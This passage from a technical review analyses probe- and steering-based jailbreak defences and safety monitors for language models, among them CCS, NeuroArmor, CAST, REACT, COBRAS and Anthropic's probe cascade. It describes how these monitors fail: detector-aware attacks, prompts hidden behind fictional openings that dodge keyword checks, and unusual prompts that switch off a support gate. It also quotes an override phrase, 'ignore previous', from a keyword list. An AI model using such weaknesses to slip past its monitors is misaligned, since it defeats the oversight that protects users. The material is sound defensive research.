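| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The first two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set, which requires labels.

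Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, while the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. A test with misleading prompts is more relevant to safety. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the hidden states still held right answers that the model no longer gave.

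### Features other than truth

CCS assumes that few features besides truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-no property of the question can satisfy the same loss. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question with an odd number of words, and do the reverse for all others. Its loss would be zero, but it would answer "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", since each has three words.

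The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, several of them on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. In one experiment, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS had previously classified the reviews' sentiment well, but its accuracy fell to chance. Many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

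A more realistic version added the opinion of a character, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text. In another experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice always answered wrongly about companies, but didn't include her opinion on the text being classified. Nearly half of the CCS probes still gave Alice's wrong answer when the text was about a company.

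CCS also made similar predictions to principal component analysis of the paired differences, even though the latter ignores the consistency requirement. Most of CCS's performance therefore seems to come from building and centring the pairs, with little added by the loss.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remedy this by grouping similar pairs and centring each group separately. If the groups correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the difference between those words. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tried this on some of their tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) and still concluded that none of the methods they studied was reliable. On mathematics problems, a remark that a character agreed with a solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation,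 which is probably less prominent in the hidden states, changed most results by less than 5 points.

The test on computer commands is the closest to safety monitoring. The methods had to rank safe sequences of commands above malicious ones after training on mostly safe examples, which is what a monitor's developers usually have. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

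A property that people care about may also be absent from the prominent features. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a different label-free method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than random guessing. Some rules in a company's usage policy may be similarly arbitrary for the model, and consistency alone would not recover those rules.

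### From true and false to safe and harmful

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to harmful statements. They paired statements such as "Women are too emotional to lead" with safe counterparts such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", then added "Yes" and "No" to each. This gives four probabilities per pair. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

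p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

The index is high when the probe accepts both the safe and the harmful statement, or rejects both. If the "Yes" probabilities are 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and each "No" probability is one minus the "Yes" probability, the index is 0.20. If the "Yes" probabilities are instead 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77.

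In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word "not" with the meaningless "ttt" in pairs that differed only by negation. This changed the larger models' contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while switching from negated to reworded pairs changed it by only 0.07. The probe was evidently responding to the effect of "not" on the sentence's meaning. But the harmful statements are also false or widely condemned, so the probe's direction could represent truth or social approval as easily as harm.

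CCS doesn't apply directly to most dangerous prompts, because a request for help is neither true nor false and has no negation. A safe variant, which is a similar request that a model could safely answer, takes the place of the negation.

### How NeuroArmor builds safe variants

Lin and colleagues prepared a bank of safe variants before testing. After removing duplicates from a set of jailbreak prompts, they had 1,725 topics and wrote a short neutral summary of each. For the Llama-3 version, a language model produced 63.5% of the summaries, and the others reused existing text about the attack's goal or the prompt itself. They inserted each summary into three fixed templates to create requests for a risk analysis, an explanation of a refusal and a lawful alternative. For a prompt about picking locks, the variants might cover the risks, the reasons not to give instructions and legal ways to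 get into one's own house.

NeuroArmor looks for a match for each new prompt in this bank, but only 18% of the test prompts had one. For the rest, it checks the first 220 characters for words such as "hack", "malware", "bomb", "base64" and "ignore previous". If it finds any, it uses templates for a safety analysis, a refusal explanation and a defensive review of the request. Otherwise, it uses templates for a harmless paraphrase, a concise direct answer and a request for clarification.

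The fallback is much cruder than the bank. If the first 220 characters of a jailbreak describe a fictional scene and the actual request comes later, the variants would keep the scene and lose the topic. A harmful request with none of the listed words would get the template for a direct answer, so its "safe" variants might still contain the request.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), which aims to reduce unnecessary refusals, creates closer matches. A language model lists the harmless elements of a harmful query, then rewrites the query with only the changes needed to remove the harm. To check that no harmful content remains, GPT-4o must respond affirmatively to the rewritten query. These variants keep more of the original wording, so fewer irrelevant differences can affect the comparison, but they require extra calls to a language model, whereas NeuroArmor fills in its templates almost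 instantly.

### The projection gap and the cosine gap

NeuroArmor compares the hidden state of the prompt x with those of its variants b₁ to b_K, all taken at the last prompt token. It uses a mean-difference direction v that points from harmful to safe states. With c for the projection onto v,

projection gap = |c(x) − (c(b₁) + … + c(b_K))/K|

cosine gap = |cos(x, v) − (cos(b₁, v) + … + cos(b_K, v))/K|

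Suppose the three variants have the states (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the direction is again (0.6, 0.8). Their projections onto the direction are 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, which average 2.0. Their cosines with it are 0.89, 0.98 and 0.60, which average 0.83. The table compares four possible prompt states with these averages.

| Prompt state | Projection | Projection gap | Cosine | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
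| (2, 0.9) | 1.92 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| (−1, −0.5) | −1.00 | 3.00 | −0.89 | 1.72 |
| (4, 1.8) | 3.84 | 1.84 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| (−2, 4) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The gaps work as intended for the first two states. They are small for the prompt close to its variants and large for the one on the harmful side. The state (4, 1.8) also has a large projection gap, although it lies further towards the safe end than any variant, because the absolute value doesn't show which side a state is on. The state (−2, 4) is 5 units from the variants' average but has no projection gap, because its displacement from that average is at a right angle to v. Joint dispersion would be high in that case, which is a reason to include it as a third feature.

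Adding the same vector to every state leaves the projection gap unchanged, because the shift cancels in the subtraction, but it can change the cosine gap. If (10, 10) were added to every state, the projection gap for (−1, −0.5) would still be 3.00, but the cosine gap would shrink from 1.72 to 0.01. Real hidden states often have a large common mean, so the cosine gap may be less sensitive than the toy example suggests unless the states are centred first.

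### The detector

The two gaps and the joint dispersion go into a one-class support vector machine. This kind of classifier learns from normal examples only and draws a boundary around nearly all of them. It first rescales the features so that each has a standard deviation of 1. It then measures how similar a new row of features z is to each training row zᵢ:

similarity = e^(−0.5‖z − zᵢ‖²)

The similarity is 1 for identical rows, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the similarities and flags the prompt as an outlier if the sum is too low. Lin and colleagues chose a setting that lets about 1% of the training rows fall outside the boundary.

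Of the 5,215 rows in the training set for Llama-3, 5,175 compare safe variants of the same topic, and only 40 come from ordinary harmless prompts. The classifier therefore learns mainly how much templated texts on the same subject differ from each other. A prompt that a person wrote freely might look abnormal just because it doesn't follow a template.

NeuroArmor did not intervene once on three tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and the model's scores were unchanged. This suggests that the problem is limited, but most of the test questions are unrelated to sensitive topics, so the results don't show whether the detector can recognise that a question about weapons or drugs is harmless.

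Besides the classifier, the trigger uses fixed rules that compare the features with percentiles of the reference data, and some of these rules also use the signed projection. Two further scores measure suspicious phrasing in the prompt and escalation over several turns of conversation. A high phrasing score together with a keyword match is enough to trigger the system, even if the hidden state looks normal.

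Once triggered, NeuroArmor changes the hidden state at the last prompt position. It may push the state along the safe direction or blend it with the average state of the safe variants, depending on the case. The aim is for the model to refuse malicious prompts and give helpful answers to harmless ones that look suspicious. The whole process took 1.2 times as long as ordinary generation, mostly because the model also has to process the variants.

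### Results on Llama-3 and Gemma-2

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 2,416 malicious prompts and 2,925 harmless ones. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two sets of questions that models tend to refuse unnecessarily. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An attack counts as successful if the system does not block the response. GPT-4 separately judged whether the responses were harmful.

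| System | Attack success rate | Harmful responses, judged by GPT-4 | Benign block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.56% | 25.66% | 30.26% |
| NeuroArmor | 1.57% | 0.87% | 22.05% |
| Steering along the safe direction | 23.92% | 18.34% | 33.54% |
| Simpler runtime intervention | 24.92% | 21.94% | 33.40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.61% | 16.97% | 9.61% |

NeuroArmor reduced the number of successful attacks from 1,004 to 38. The loose definition of success does not fully explain this improvement, because harmful responses also fell from 620 to 21 according to the outside judge, and from 579 to 24 in a manual review by Lin and colleagues. Attacks built with knowledge of the detector succeeded more often, in 8 to 16% of cases on Llama-3 and 12 to 22% on Gemma-2.

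Attacks spread over several turns were harder to stop. On a separate set of 600, their success rate fell from 84% to 14%. In the main test, 26 of the 38 remaining successes came from in-the-wild prompts, which are jailbreaks that people had written and shared online.

The lower benign block rate is more surprising, since a defence normally adds refusals. NeuroArmor blocked 240 fewer harmless prompts than the undefended model, and OR-Bench-Hard accounts for 232 of that difference. It still blocked 48% of the prompts in that set.

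Llama Guard 3's much lower figure on harmless prompts, 9.61%, is probably not comparable. The model alone refuses 30.26% of these prompts, and a filter can only add refusals, so the combined rate could not be lower than that. The 9.61% may count only the prompts that the filter flagged.

The results on Gemma-2-9B were similar. Attack success fell from 53.52% to 1.90%, and the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful fell from 30.75% to 1.32%. The pooled block rate for the three sets of harmless prompts fell from 41.4% to 26.5%. Gemma-2 was more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, which still succeeded 26% of the time.

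### Removing parts of the system

Lin and colleagues repeated the Llama-3 test with parts of NeuroArmor removed or simplified.

| Version | Attack success rate | Benign block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.57% | 22.05% |
| No safe variants | 30.32% | 34.33% |
| Trigger uses projection only | 6.02% | 50.76% |
| Pushes along the safe direction only | 23.48% | 35.29% |
| Intervenes on every input | 0% | 100% |
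| Detects but never intervenes | 39.43% | 33.44% |

Intervening on every input stops all attacks but also blocks every harmless prompt, so the system's usefulness depends on deciding when and how to intervene.

Safe variants make the largest difference on attacks. Without them, the attack success rate rises from 1.57% to 30.32%. If the version without variants kept the keyword and phrasing rules, this is evidence that those rules alone don't explain the low success rate. It doesn't isolate the value of the consistency check, because the variants also supply the target towards which the system moves the hidden state. A version that used the variants only for detection, or only as targets, would separate the two roles.

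The projection-only version stops most attacks but blocks more than half of the harmless prompts. The cosine gap, the dispersion or both therefore seem to help mainly by preventing false alarms.

The last row shows roughly how comparable these runs are, because a detector that never intervenes should leave the model's responses unchanged. In the main experiment it did, with the same 41.56% attack success as the undefended model. In the ablation, attack success was 39.43%, and the benign block rate was 33.44% instead of 30.26%. Differences of 2 or 3 points between versions may therefore mean little.

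A further set of ablations is similarly puzzling. Lin and colleagues removed three of the steering operations one at a time. Attack success stayed at around 2%, but the benign block rate rose to 35.4%, 35.5% and 35.4%. They interpret this as evidence that the operations work as a coordinated whole. But three different removals are unlikely to have almost exactly the same effect on harmless prompts, so some other setting may have differed between the full system and all the ablated versions. The drop in attack success is large enough to be credible despite this doubt, but the improvement on harmless prompts is less certain.

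### Layers and number of variants

NeuroArmor reads and changes the hidden state at the model's final layer. Other layers gave a very different balance between the two kinds of error:

| Layer, counted from the end | Attack success rate | Benign block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth | 17.20% | 5.10% |
| Fourth | 12.60% | 5.70% |
| Second | 10.30% | 6.00% |
| Last | 1.57% | 22.05% |

A service that mostly handles harmless questions might prefer the second-to-last layer. But the low benign block rates need an explanation, since the undefended model blocks 30.26% of the 2,925 harmless prompts. If the layer sweep used all of them, intervening at an earlier layer must have undone more than 700 of the model's own refusals. A simpler explanation would be that the sweep used a different or smaller set.

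The sweep also changes detection and intervention together, because both use the same layer. The final layer may be better for recognising attacks, or it may be a better place to force a refusal, since little computation remains before the model produces its next word. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) argues against relying on any fixed layer, because the most informative layer can vary even between prompts for the same model.

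The number of variants, K, matters up to a point:

| K | Llama-3 attack success rate | Llama-3 benign block rate | Gemma-2 attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.80% | 37.80% | 7.20% |
| 2 | 2.40% | 36.10% | 3.80% |
| 3 | 1.57% | 22.05% | 1.90% |
| 4 | 1.52% | 22.15% | 1.85% |
| 5 | 1.48% | 22.20% | 1.82% |

Attack success falls gradually, as expected if each extra variant made the average more reliable. The benign block rate instead drops by 14 points between two variants and three, then stays level. This drop may be due more to the third variant's content than to the number of variants. The third template listed in Lin and colleagues' bank asks for a lawful alternative, and is the only one of the three that offers the user practical help. If they added the templates in that order, the versions with one or two variants lacked the template best suited to recovering a helpful answer.

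### Whether inconsistency means danger

A large gap between the hidden states of a prompt and its safe variants may come from the harmful request, but jailbreaks also differ from the variants in length, style and format. CCS has a similar problem with the words "Yes" and "No", and reduces it by centring each group separately. For safe variants, one could estimate the average shift between harmless prompts and their own variants, then subtract it. NeuroArmor's reference data contain too few ordinary prompts to estimate this shift well.

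The keyword list causes a problem because it affects the hidden-state features as well as the trigger. A question about how to "hack together" a bookshelf contains a listed word, so NeuroArmor would compare it with variants about safety analysis and refusal. If the question used "build" instead, NeuroArmor would compare it with a paraphrase and a direct answer. The gaps could therefore differ between the two prompts even if their own hidden states were nearly identical. Using the same templates for every prompt would remove this effect.

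Base64, one of the attack types in the test set, is also on the keyword list. Any prompt that mentions "base64" in its first 220 characters gets the risk templates, and obfuscation also raises the phrasing score. All 300 Base64 attacks succeeded against the undefended model, and none succeeded against NeuroArmor. Only one succeeded against unconditional steering, which has no detector, so these attacks are a weak test of detection in any case. They do not explain the overall result, since attack success still falls from 33.3% to 1.8% without them.

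The bank might also give an advantage if the test prompts resemble the prompts used to build it. Since only 18% of test prompts matched a stored entry, most of the improvement must come from the fallback templates, unless the matches include nearly all the attacks. Lin and colleagues also report no exact overlap between the reference and test prompts and no shared goals across the splits after normalisation. This is reassuring, but hard to reconcile with 18% of test prompts exactly matching a stored entry.

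*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also uses consistency as a training target. It pairs a clean prompt with a version inside a misleading wrapper and trains the model to have similar hidden states for both. It penalises differences only over the ending that the two prompts share, because training on all token positions made the model behave erratically. This training reduces a difference that may cause bad behaviour, but using the difference for detection requires the stronger assumption that a larger difference indicates a more dangerous outcome.

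Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested a version of that assumption. They took harmful requests that the model refused and placed them inside jailbreak wrappers. In three models, they measured how much the wrapper changed the size of the query, key and value vectors, which the attention layers compute from hidden states. The changes were large but nearly identical whether the model complied or refused, so a large internal change can result from the wrapper alone. The measurements did not include direction, so a gap along a safety direction might still separate compliance from refusal better.

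In a second experiment, Gautam and colleagues sampled 100 responses from each model to one harmful prompt in one wrapper. Linear probes on hidden states from the first ten response tokens predicted compliance well for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but less well for Mistral-7B. Part of that accuracy may come from the opening words, which often reveal a refusal. Because the prompt never changed, the hidden state at its last token was the same for every response, and its differences from the hidden states of any safe variants would have been the same too. A consistency check on the prompt can therefore estimate how likely a model is to comply, but it cannot distinguish the responses that comply from those that refuse.

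## Routing inputs by signed projection

A router selects how a system handles each input. NeuroArmor, for example, can leave a prompt alone, push the model towards a refusal or steer it towards a helpful answer. A router can make this choice using the sign of a projection, without a separately trained classifier, although the sign test is itself a linear classifier. Such routers differ from ordinary probes mainly in how researchers choose the direction and threshold, and in how the system uses the result.

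### Why a sign test is a linear classifier

Suppose a system treats an input as safe when c(h) ≥ t. For a unit direction v, this is the same as

v·h − t ≥ 0

which is a linear probe with weights v and constant −t. A sign test is the case t = 0. In the toy example with direction (0.6, 0.8), the midpoint between the class means projects to 1.0. Checking whether c(h) is at least 1 means computing 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ − 1 and checking whether the result is at least zero. Centring on a reference state h₀ leaves the weights alone and changes the constant to −t − v·h₀.

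The cosine similarity rule cos(h, v) ≥ θ has a flat boundary only if θ is zero, and then it gives the same answer as the sign test. For any other threshold, the boundary is a cone around v. The rule is still linear in the hidden state after rescaling that state to length 1.

The direction usually also comes from labelled data. If v is a mean difference and t is the projection of the midpoint between the class means, the rule assigns each hidden state to the class with the nearer mean, which is a standard classifier. A sign rule can, however, avoid fitting v and t to the routing decision itself. For example, researchers might take a direction estimated from harmful and safe prompts, fix the threshold at zero and use the sign to choose between two ways of steering. This saves work, but it gives no reason to expect zero to be a good threshold.

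Researchers usually judge a classifier by comparing its output with labels, but a router's value depends on what happens after it acts. Two of the nine prompts in the first section's table show the difference. The model already refuses prompt D, which is unsafe, so flagging D counts as a success even though sending it to a refusal changes nothing. The model also refuses prompt F, which is harmless. Flagging F counts as a false alarm, but it helps the user if the router then steers the model towards an answer.

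### The signed projection in NeuroArmor

NeuroArmor's trained detector doesn't use the signed projection c, but some of the fixed rules that Lin and colleagues wrote around the detector do. On Llama-3, two of these rules are:

- A prompt is a severe outlier if c is below −0.10 and the projection gap is above 0.077, the median gap in the reference data. A severe outlier triggers an intervention by itself.
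- A prompt is a moderate outlier if c is below −0.05 and the gap is above the same median. This triggers an intervention only with further evidence, such as an outlier verdict from the support vector machine.

An input can also qualify for either category through conditions that don't involve c. The table applies the two rules above to four invented prompts whose other features are ordinary.

| c for the prompt | Average c for its safe variants | Projection gap | Result |
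|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | severe outlier, intervention |
| −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | moderate outlier, more evidence needed |
| −0.30 | −0.26 | 0.04 | neither |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | neither |

The top and bottom rows have the same gap and differ only in which side the prompt lies on. The rule therefore restores some of the information that the gap's absolute value removes.

The gap condition is often redundant. If the variants' average projection is zero or higher, every prompt with c below −0.10 has a gap above 0.10, which exceeds the required 0.077. The rule then reduces to a single threshold on c, so a linear classifier can trigger the system. On Gemma-2, where the median gap is 0.133, the gap condition is redundant if the variants' average is at least 0.033.

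The threshold of −0.10 is the same for both models, but the gap thresholds come from each model's own reference data. Lin and colleagues don't subtract a reference mean from c, so how far −0.10 is from the c values of typical harmless prompts depends on where each model's hidden states are relative to the origin.

Once the system has decided to intervene, c helps to choose the action. The rules work in this order:

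1. For a conversation of several turns, rewrite the next assistant turn as a safe continuation.
2. If c is strongly negative and the projection gap is large, reflect the hidden state towards the safe side.
3. If the prompt meets one of four combinations of conditions on phrasing, severity, gaps and dispersion, blend its hidden state with the average of its safe variants. Three of the four combinations also set a limit on c.
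4. Otherwise, push the hidden state along the safe direction.

Reflection computes h′ = h − λcv, which changes the projection from c to (1 − λ)c. With the default λ of 1.25, a projection of −0.30 becomes +0.075. The further a state lies on the harmful side, the further reflection moves it. The plain push moves a state by 0.22 times its length by default, regardless of its projection. For a state of length 10, that is 2.2, compared with 0.375 for the reflection in the example above.

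These rules determine which way to steer the model, but whether it refuses or answers helpfully matters more to users. Lin and colleagues describe a recovery branch for harmless prompts that look suspicious, but they give no numerical condition for selecting it, so it is unclear how much the sign of c affects whether the model refuses or helps.

No reported ablation removes c alone. The closest one removes reflection, the step that depends most directly on the sign. This raised the attack success rate from 1.57% to 2.02%, or about 11 more successful attacks out of 2,416. The benign block rate rose from 22.05% to 35.44%, or almost 400 more harmless prompts blocked out of 2,925.

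This is only partial evidence for the sign, since removing the blending step or an alignment step had almost the same effect. The alignment step pushes along a transformed version of the safe direction, but the rules that Lin and colleagues list for their main runs don't include it as an option. If the system never selected it, removing it should have changed nothing, which adds to the earlier doubts about these ablations.

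### Conditional activation steering

Conditional activation steering (CAST) uses one direction to decide whether to steer a model and another to steer it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* because adding a refusal vector to every input makes a model refuse harmless requests too. For example, a small Qwen model steered on every input declined to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST, it answered, but it incorrectly named the European Union as the first country.

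The gate compares a hidden state h with its projection onto a condition vector w:

steer if sim(h, proj_w h) > θ, where proj_w h = (h·w / w·w) w

Here sim is cosine similarity. Once the condition holds, the system adds the refusal vector at every later step of generation.

This formula looks like a test of which side h is on, but it drops the sign. The projection proj_w h always points towards the same side as h, so the similarity works out as

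sim(h, proj_w h) = |h·w| / (‖h‖ ‖w‖) = |cos(h, w)|

With w = (0.6, 0.8), the opposite states (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both have a similarity of 0.89. In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply tanh to each entry of the projection, but a state and its exact opposite still have the same similarity. The gate can still work because uncentred hidden states share a large common mean, so nearly all of them may lie on one side of zero. The size of the cosine can then separate the classes.

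CAST fits its gate to the decision of whether to steer. For a harmfulness condition, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with an ordinary request and took the first principal component of the centred states. They then used a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether to steer when the projection is above or below that threshold. *PatchBench* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, searches thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. For a 32-layer model and both directions of comparison, that would give about 64,000 candidate rules.

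The same kind of gate can choose between two opposite actions. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) applies it to logical arguments, which models tend to judge by whether the conclusion is believable. The system uses the condition vector to detect whether an argument is valid, then steers in the negative direction for valid arguments and in the positive direction for invalid ones. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CAST, which uses one direction and one threshold, did about as well as a nearest-neighbour version of the gate. On a Llama model of the same size, the nearest-neighbour version did significantly better and raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

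*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) compares CAST with DSAS, which scales the steering by a probe's output instead of switching it on or off. The paper measures how often models continue a prompt with toxic text, at steering strengths that keep the loss of general ability within a fixed limit.

| Method | Toxic continuations, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic continuations, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
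| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |

Neither the hard gate nor the gradual one was consistently better. GAPS keeps the existing gate but restricts which entries of the hidden state are changed. It ignores entries whose values barely distinguish toxic from non-toxic text, and changes each remaining entry only if its current value is more likely under the toxic examples than under the non-toxic ones. If the two groups have equal variance, this test checks whether the value is on the toxic side of the midpoint between the group means.

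With DSAS, the same restriction reduced toxic continuations on Gemma-3 from 3.52% to 0.48%. The rule for when to steer was unchanged, so a router's results can depend heavily on the action it triggers.

### REACT's gate

*REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the signed projection described at the start of this section, and its tests separate the gate from the steering. It works on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. It changes one hidden state, at the third token of the chain of thought, and lets the model continue without further intervention.

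A separate gate decides whether to make this change:

s(h) = (h − m)·w, and the system steers if s(h) ≥ τ

The unit direction w points from the average harmless state to the average harmful one, and m is the mean of all the training states. The two classes are the same size, so m is the midpoint between their means and τ = 0 would be a centred sign test. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the direction on 720 prompts and used another 180, half of them harmless, to set τ. They chose the threshold that caught the most harmful requests while triggering the gate on at most 5% of the harmless ones, or four out of 90.

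The gate and the steering use different vectors. Zhang and colleagues estimated the steering vector from 170 pairs of safe and unsafe responses, then adjusted it to make safe continuations more likely. They tested the system on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with three runs per condition. StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench are sets of harmful requests. A response counts as safe if Llama Guard 3 classifies both the chain of thought and the answer as safe.

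| System | Safe on StrongREJECT | Safe on SORRY-Bench prompts | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests that trigger steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.06% | 47.48% | 5.33% | – |
| CAST, same training data | 65.08% | 70.00% | 5.47% | 1.20% |
| REACT's steering on every input | 82.05% | 75.11% | 10.67% | 100% |
| REACT with its gate | 82.05% | 74.96% | 5.40% | 4.67% |

On StrongREJECT, the outputs with and without the gate were identical token for token, so the gate added no safety on harmful requests. It helped on harmless requests, where it cut the refusal rate almost in half, back to the model's normal level. Smaller models showed the same pattern. The 7-billion-parameter version refused 15.8% of harmless requests when every input was steered and 9.0% with the gate.

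CAST and REACT use different steering vectors as well as different routers, and Zhang and colleagues did not run CAST without its gate, so the comparison does not show that REACT has the better router. A better test kept REACT's steering and replaced its gate with one that used the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Safety on harmful requests stayed the same, and the share of harmless requests that triggered steering fell from 4.67% to 0.80%. Most of the original false triggers were therefore avoidable, although they had hardly affected the refusal rate.

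These prompts are fairly easy to route. The harmless ones are ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the gate's training data also contrast openly harmful requests with harmless ones. Many of NeuroArmor's harmless test prompts resemble harmful requests, so they would be a harder test of a centred projection.

REACT also provides evidence that the best token for detecting an unsafe response may not be the best token for steering. Probes that predicted whether a response would be unsafe had an AUROC of 0.648 at the end of the prompt, 0.714 at the third token of the chain of thought and 0.750 at the fifth. But applying the same steering vector at the third token raised the share of safe responses by 49 percentage points, compared with 27 at the fifth and 8 to 12 at the seventh to ninth.

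Timing matters so much because the intervention works mainly by changing the next word. Steering usually replaced "I" with "the", which changed the rest of the response. Forcing that word without changing the hidden state produced about 98% of the improvement, while changing the hidden state but keeping the original word produced almost none. For this model, a router could get nearly the same result by inserting a word.

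### Support gates

A projection gives every input a score, including inputs unlike anything in the data that produced the direction. A mathematics question might happen to project onto the harmful side, and a sign rule would then steer it. A support gate weakens the steering when an input lies far from the reference data.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, combine a support gate with a gradual version of the sign test. Their method, COBRAS, scales its steering by two factors:

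s = 1 / (1 + e^(2κ cos(h, μ)))

g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

The unit vector μ points from undesired to desired behaviour. The factor s is 0.5 when the cosine is zero, larger on the undesired side and smaller on the desired side. κ sets how abruptly s changes. The factor g depends on r, the share of reference prompts that have better support than the current one. COBRAS measures support by how close the prompt's hidden state is to both the desired and the undesired examples, with weights it learns from the two groups. Steering keeps its full strength until r passes p, then weakens and reaches zero when the prompt has less support than every reference prompt.

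The table uses κ = 5 and p = 0.9.

| Cosine with μ | s | r | g | s × g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.12 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.88 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The last three inputs have the same alignment, so a sign test or any other rule based only on the cosine would treat them identically.

Dalili and colleagues tested a simpler support gate, based on the distance to the nearest undesired examples, with four methods for steering Llama-3.1-8B toward more truthful answers. With the gate, all four methods kept scores on mathematics problems (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU) close to those of the unsteered model. The gate also lowered TruthfulQA scores, which combine truthfulness and informativeness, by 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points. COBRAS lost the most but still scored highest, at 63.6%, compared with 43.0% for the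 unsteered model.

COBRAS leaves unfamiliar inputs alone, while Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting blocks them. A defence against attacks may need to block them, because an attacker could try to make a prompt so unusual that a support gate switches the steering off. But blocking every unusual prompt would affect many harmless users. A router can avoid this choice by sending uncertain inputs to a slower and more reliable check.

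### Probe-first cascades

In a probe-first cascade, a cheap probe examines every input and sends a small share of them to a more expensive model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published designs of this kind in January 2026. The expected cost per input is

C₁ + q × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the probe, q is the share of inputs that it passes on, and C₂ is the cost of the second stage. A cascade is cheaper than running the second stage on everything if C₁ is less than (1 − q) × C₂.

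Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system, which looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version of the cascade used a small language model as its first stage, at about a third of the cost of the second. It passed on about 10% of traffic. With the second stage's cost as the unit, the total was

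0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. Making the second stage cheaper would have saved little, so Anthropic replaced the first stage with a linear probe.

The probe requires very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. When Anthropic ran the new cascade alongside real traffic for a month, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the second stage. The cascade therefore used about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic, an eighth of what the earlier cascade used.

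| Anthropic's system | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small model first | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a linear probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

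The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it only passes flagged exchanges to the second stage. The probe flagged 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so about one flagged exchange in 110 ended in a refusal. The probe's score also counts in the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to −0.25, so the classifier's score can outweigh the probe's, but only if it is negative enough.

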